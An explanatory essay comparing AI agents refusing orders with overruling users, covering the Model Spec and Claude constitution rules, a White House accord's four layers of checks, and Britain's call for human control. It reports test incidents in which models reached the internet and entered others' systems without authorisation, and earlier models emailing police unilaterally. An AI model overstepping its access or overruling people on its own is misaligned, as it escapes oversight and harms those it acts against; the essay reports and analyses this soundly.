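A general-purpose AI agent counts as high-risk only if somebody intends it for a high-risk use. For other uses, how it behaves towards the person directing it depends mostly on its developer's rules. Those rules treat refusing an order very differently from overruling the person who gave it.

An AI model that refuses only withholds its own help, while one that overrules blocks or counteracts what people do themselves. Suppose a clerk asks an AI agent to pay a suspicious invoice:

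| What the agent does | What the clerk can still do | Refusing or overruling? |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to make the payment and explains why | Pay through the bank's website | Refusing |
| Declines, when only the agent can make payments | Nothing, until someone else steps in | Refusing in form, blocking in effect |
| Cancels a payment that the clerk has already made | Start again, if the agent allows it | Overruling |
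| Freezes the account and emails the police | Very little | Overruling |

The second row will matter more as companies route more of their work through agents. An agent's refusal locks people out of a task if they have no other way to do it, but otherwise does little to restrict them.

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

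*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user think about it, which counts as a warning on the ladder of authority. It should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

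Mowshowitz also describes a new section on oversight, under which the model should support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should report any disagreement with their decisions. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. It should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

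OpenAI has good reason to include that last rule. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes, among other recent incidents, four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests.

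Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, published as a constitution in January 2026, allow Claude to act as a "conscientious objector". It can raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. Anthropic wants Claude to object in order to avoid taking part rather than to steer the outcome, and warns that a model could misuse even refusal as leverage. It also prefers Claude to object before starting a task rather than abandon one halfway.

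The constitution also addresses unilateral action like that taken by earlier Claude models in tests, such as emailing the police. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe wrongdoing without permission could in principle be right once other options have run out. But it does not think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, and wants Claude to rule this out for now. Anthropic could relax this position if it came to trust later models more.

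Both companies thus allow a model to refuse and expect it not to overrule people on its own initiative. Their documents are more permissive when the model overrules someone on another person's instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A bank could therefore build an application that holds a clerk's payment even if the clerk objects. The authority over the clerk would then come from the bank, and the model should not expand it.

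The effect of a written rule also depends on how well models are trained to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the revised Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about hard cases. A request to overrule somebody in an apparent emergency is likely to be a hard case.

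### The White House accord and Britain's call for control

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino describes the four layers of checks that the accord calls for:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it enters computer systems in unintended ways.
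2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

In December, the companies agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee's first compliance review is less firm: the companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

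The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Its text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

The accord does not settle when a model may overrule a user. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as intended without reviewing any case in which its model blocked a customer. The accord is still relevant because a model that enters other people's systems is acting outside any mandate, which the first layer is supposed to catch.

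Britain has proposed a broader principle. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, which Burnham wants to call the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
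- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the proposal does not address everyday conflicts between a machine and its operator. It does not specify which humans must have control or how quickly they must be able to step in. If it required every operator to be able to cancel every intervention, it would conflict with British railway law, but TPWS would easily comply if the proposal only required that some responsible person be able to change or withdraw the machine's authority. The government's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before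 the next G20 meeting.

### Should a person always have the last word?

The first argument for always giving humans final authority is that it makes it clearer who should answer for a decision. Inagaki describes a principle of "human-centred automation", under which the person ultimately responsible for safety must be in command. If an AI system blocks a treatment and the patient dies, it is less clear who should answer for the death, because the doctor did not choose that outcome and the system's developers never knew the patient.

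It also protects people from a machine that is bad at recognising exceptions. Suppose one order in 10,000 is dangerous enough to overrule, and an AI agent recognises every such order but also mistakes 1% of the harmless ones for emergencies. It would overrule people wrongly about 100 times for each time it was right.

Developers cannot yet offer much assurance against such errors. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This strongly supports keeping people able to stop an AI system, but gives weaker support for letting any individual user cancel anything it does.

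The case for exceptions is strongest when people are too slow to respond. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation for balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, provided the system works within preset limits and has a fallback. An engineer's right to approve each adjustment would be useless there, because a failure could spread before the engineer read the request. A rule without exceptions would also fail to protect a pilot who has passed out, or train passengers whose driver has missed a red signal.

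Sharma and Pursiainen offer a way to reconcile the two positions, which they call "human-in-command". People set the machine's goals, its safety limits and the point at which it must hand a problem back, and the machine may act without approval inside those limits. Train protection fits this description, since Parliament and the railway industry decided beforehand when the brakes would come on and chose to take that decision away from the driver.

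Human command of this kind is most convincing when the people who set the limits can predict what the machine will do, as they could with TPWS. When a bank's directors let a machine-learning system block "suspicious" payments, they approve its purpose and the maximum penalty it can impose, but they don't know which payments it will block.
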